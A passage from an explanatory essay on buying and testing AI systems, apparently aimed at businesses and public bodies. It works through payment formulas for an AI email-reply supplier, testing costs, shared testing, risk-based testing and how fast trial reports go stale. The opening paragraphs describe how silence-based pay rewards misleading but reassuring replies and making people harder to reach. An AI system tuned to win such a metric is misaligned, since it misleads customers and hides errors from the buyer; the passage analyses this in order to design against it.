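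Of these, 2,000 received a wrong reply. The formula is the same as the earlier one for the approval rate, with customers' silence in place of managers' approval, and it creates a similar incentive. The supplier earns an extra $15 a month if it makes one more reply in every hundred correct. It earns an extra $25 if customers stay silent after one more wrong reply in every hundred, which it could achieve with more reassuring wording or by making it harder to reach a person.

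A longer waiting period helps. Suppose that after 30 days only 30% of customers who got wrong replies have stayed silent, while 95% of those who got correct replies still have. The supplier can then charge for 7,875 cases. One more correct reply per hundred is worth $65 a month to the supplier, compared with $25 for keeping one more in every hundred misled customers quiet. But 750 of the paid cases are still wrong, including those of customers who gave up and went to another business.

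The company can check a random sample of the resolved cases against its records and pay only for the proportion that are correct. With the three-day rule, about 78% would pass, so it would pay for roughly 7,125 cases instead of 9,125. The supplier would then gain nothing from a convincing wrong answer. The company should also count each customer's problem once, however many emails it takes. Otherwise, the supplier could charge for a second case when a customer writes again on the sixth day about a missing refund.

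Federal agencies may use similar incentives, but Vought requires them to consider carefully whether the measures that determine payment reflect the outcomes they want. "No further contact within three days" would be a poor measure for a benefits office, where people may stop asking because they wrongly believe they are ineligible.

### Delay, cost and expiry

Testing postpones the benefits of a good system. If the email company's AI had a 5% error rate, a two-week test would cost the company about $13,250 in lost savings, plus $840 for the checks. But deploying the bad system from the earlier example and then rebuilding the team would cost it $130,500. If these are the only two possibilities, testing first is worthwhile when the managers think there is at least a 10% chance that the system is the bad one.

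The objection is much stronger when the decision is easy to reverse. Suppose the company could bring back its old team at no cost and would detect a bad system within a month. It would then risk only $3,500 by starting immediately, so testing first would be worthwhile only if the managers were at least 84% sure the system was bad. Otherwise, they should start using it and measure its performance on real emails.

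Small buyers have less to gain from a test. A shop with 200 emails a month would lose only $70 a month from the system with a 25% error rate, so it would be foolish to spend $840 finding out whether to buy it. It could instead check 25 replies for about $50, which would usually show that the error rate was far above 8%. Although a small shop can't negotiate special terms with a large supplier, it can choose a monthly plan over a three-year one.

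Shared testing would reduce the cost further. If 20 shops split the $840 test, each would pay $42. Each would still need to check some replies to its own customers, because one shop might accept returns for 30 days and another for 14. M-25-22 ordered GSA to build a repository where federal agencies can share tools, contract clauses and prices. Only the executive branch has access, so a city council or a small hospital can't use it.

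Buyers can also match the amount of testing to the harm an error could do. American rules do this with the high-impact category, but that category depends on whether AI output is the main basis for a decision. If a doctor chooses a treatment after reading an AI summary of a patient's record, the hospital could argue that the doctor's judgement is the main basis, even if the summary omitted an allergy. It would be better to base testing on how much harm an error could do and how likely somebody is to catch it in time. By that standard, the NHS could let staff use Copilot for meeting notes after a brief check but would need to test patient summaries thoroughly.

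Trial results go out of date partly because models change and partly because reports are published slowly. The cross-government Copilot trial ended in December 2024, and its report came out the following June. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its trial in March 2025 but didn't publish its evaluation until January 2026, so the evaluation described the product as it had been at least ten months earlier.

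Most parts of a good test remain useful long after its result is out of date. The email company can reuse its definition of a correct reply, its marking instructions and many of its old emails, and it already knows how often its staff make mistakes. To test a new model, the company has to pay only for new replies and for someone to mark them. Checking 170 replies at three minutes each would take eight and a half hours and cost $340.
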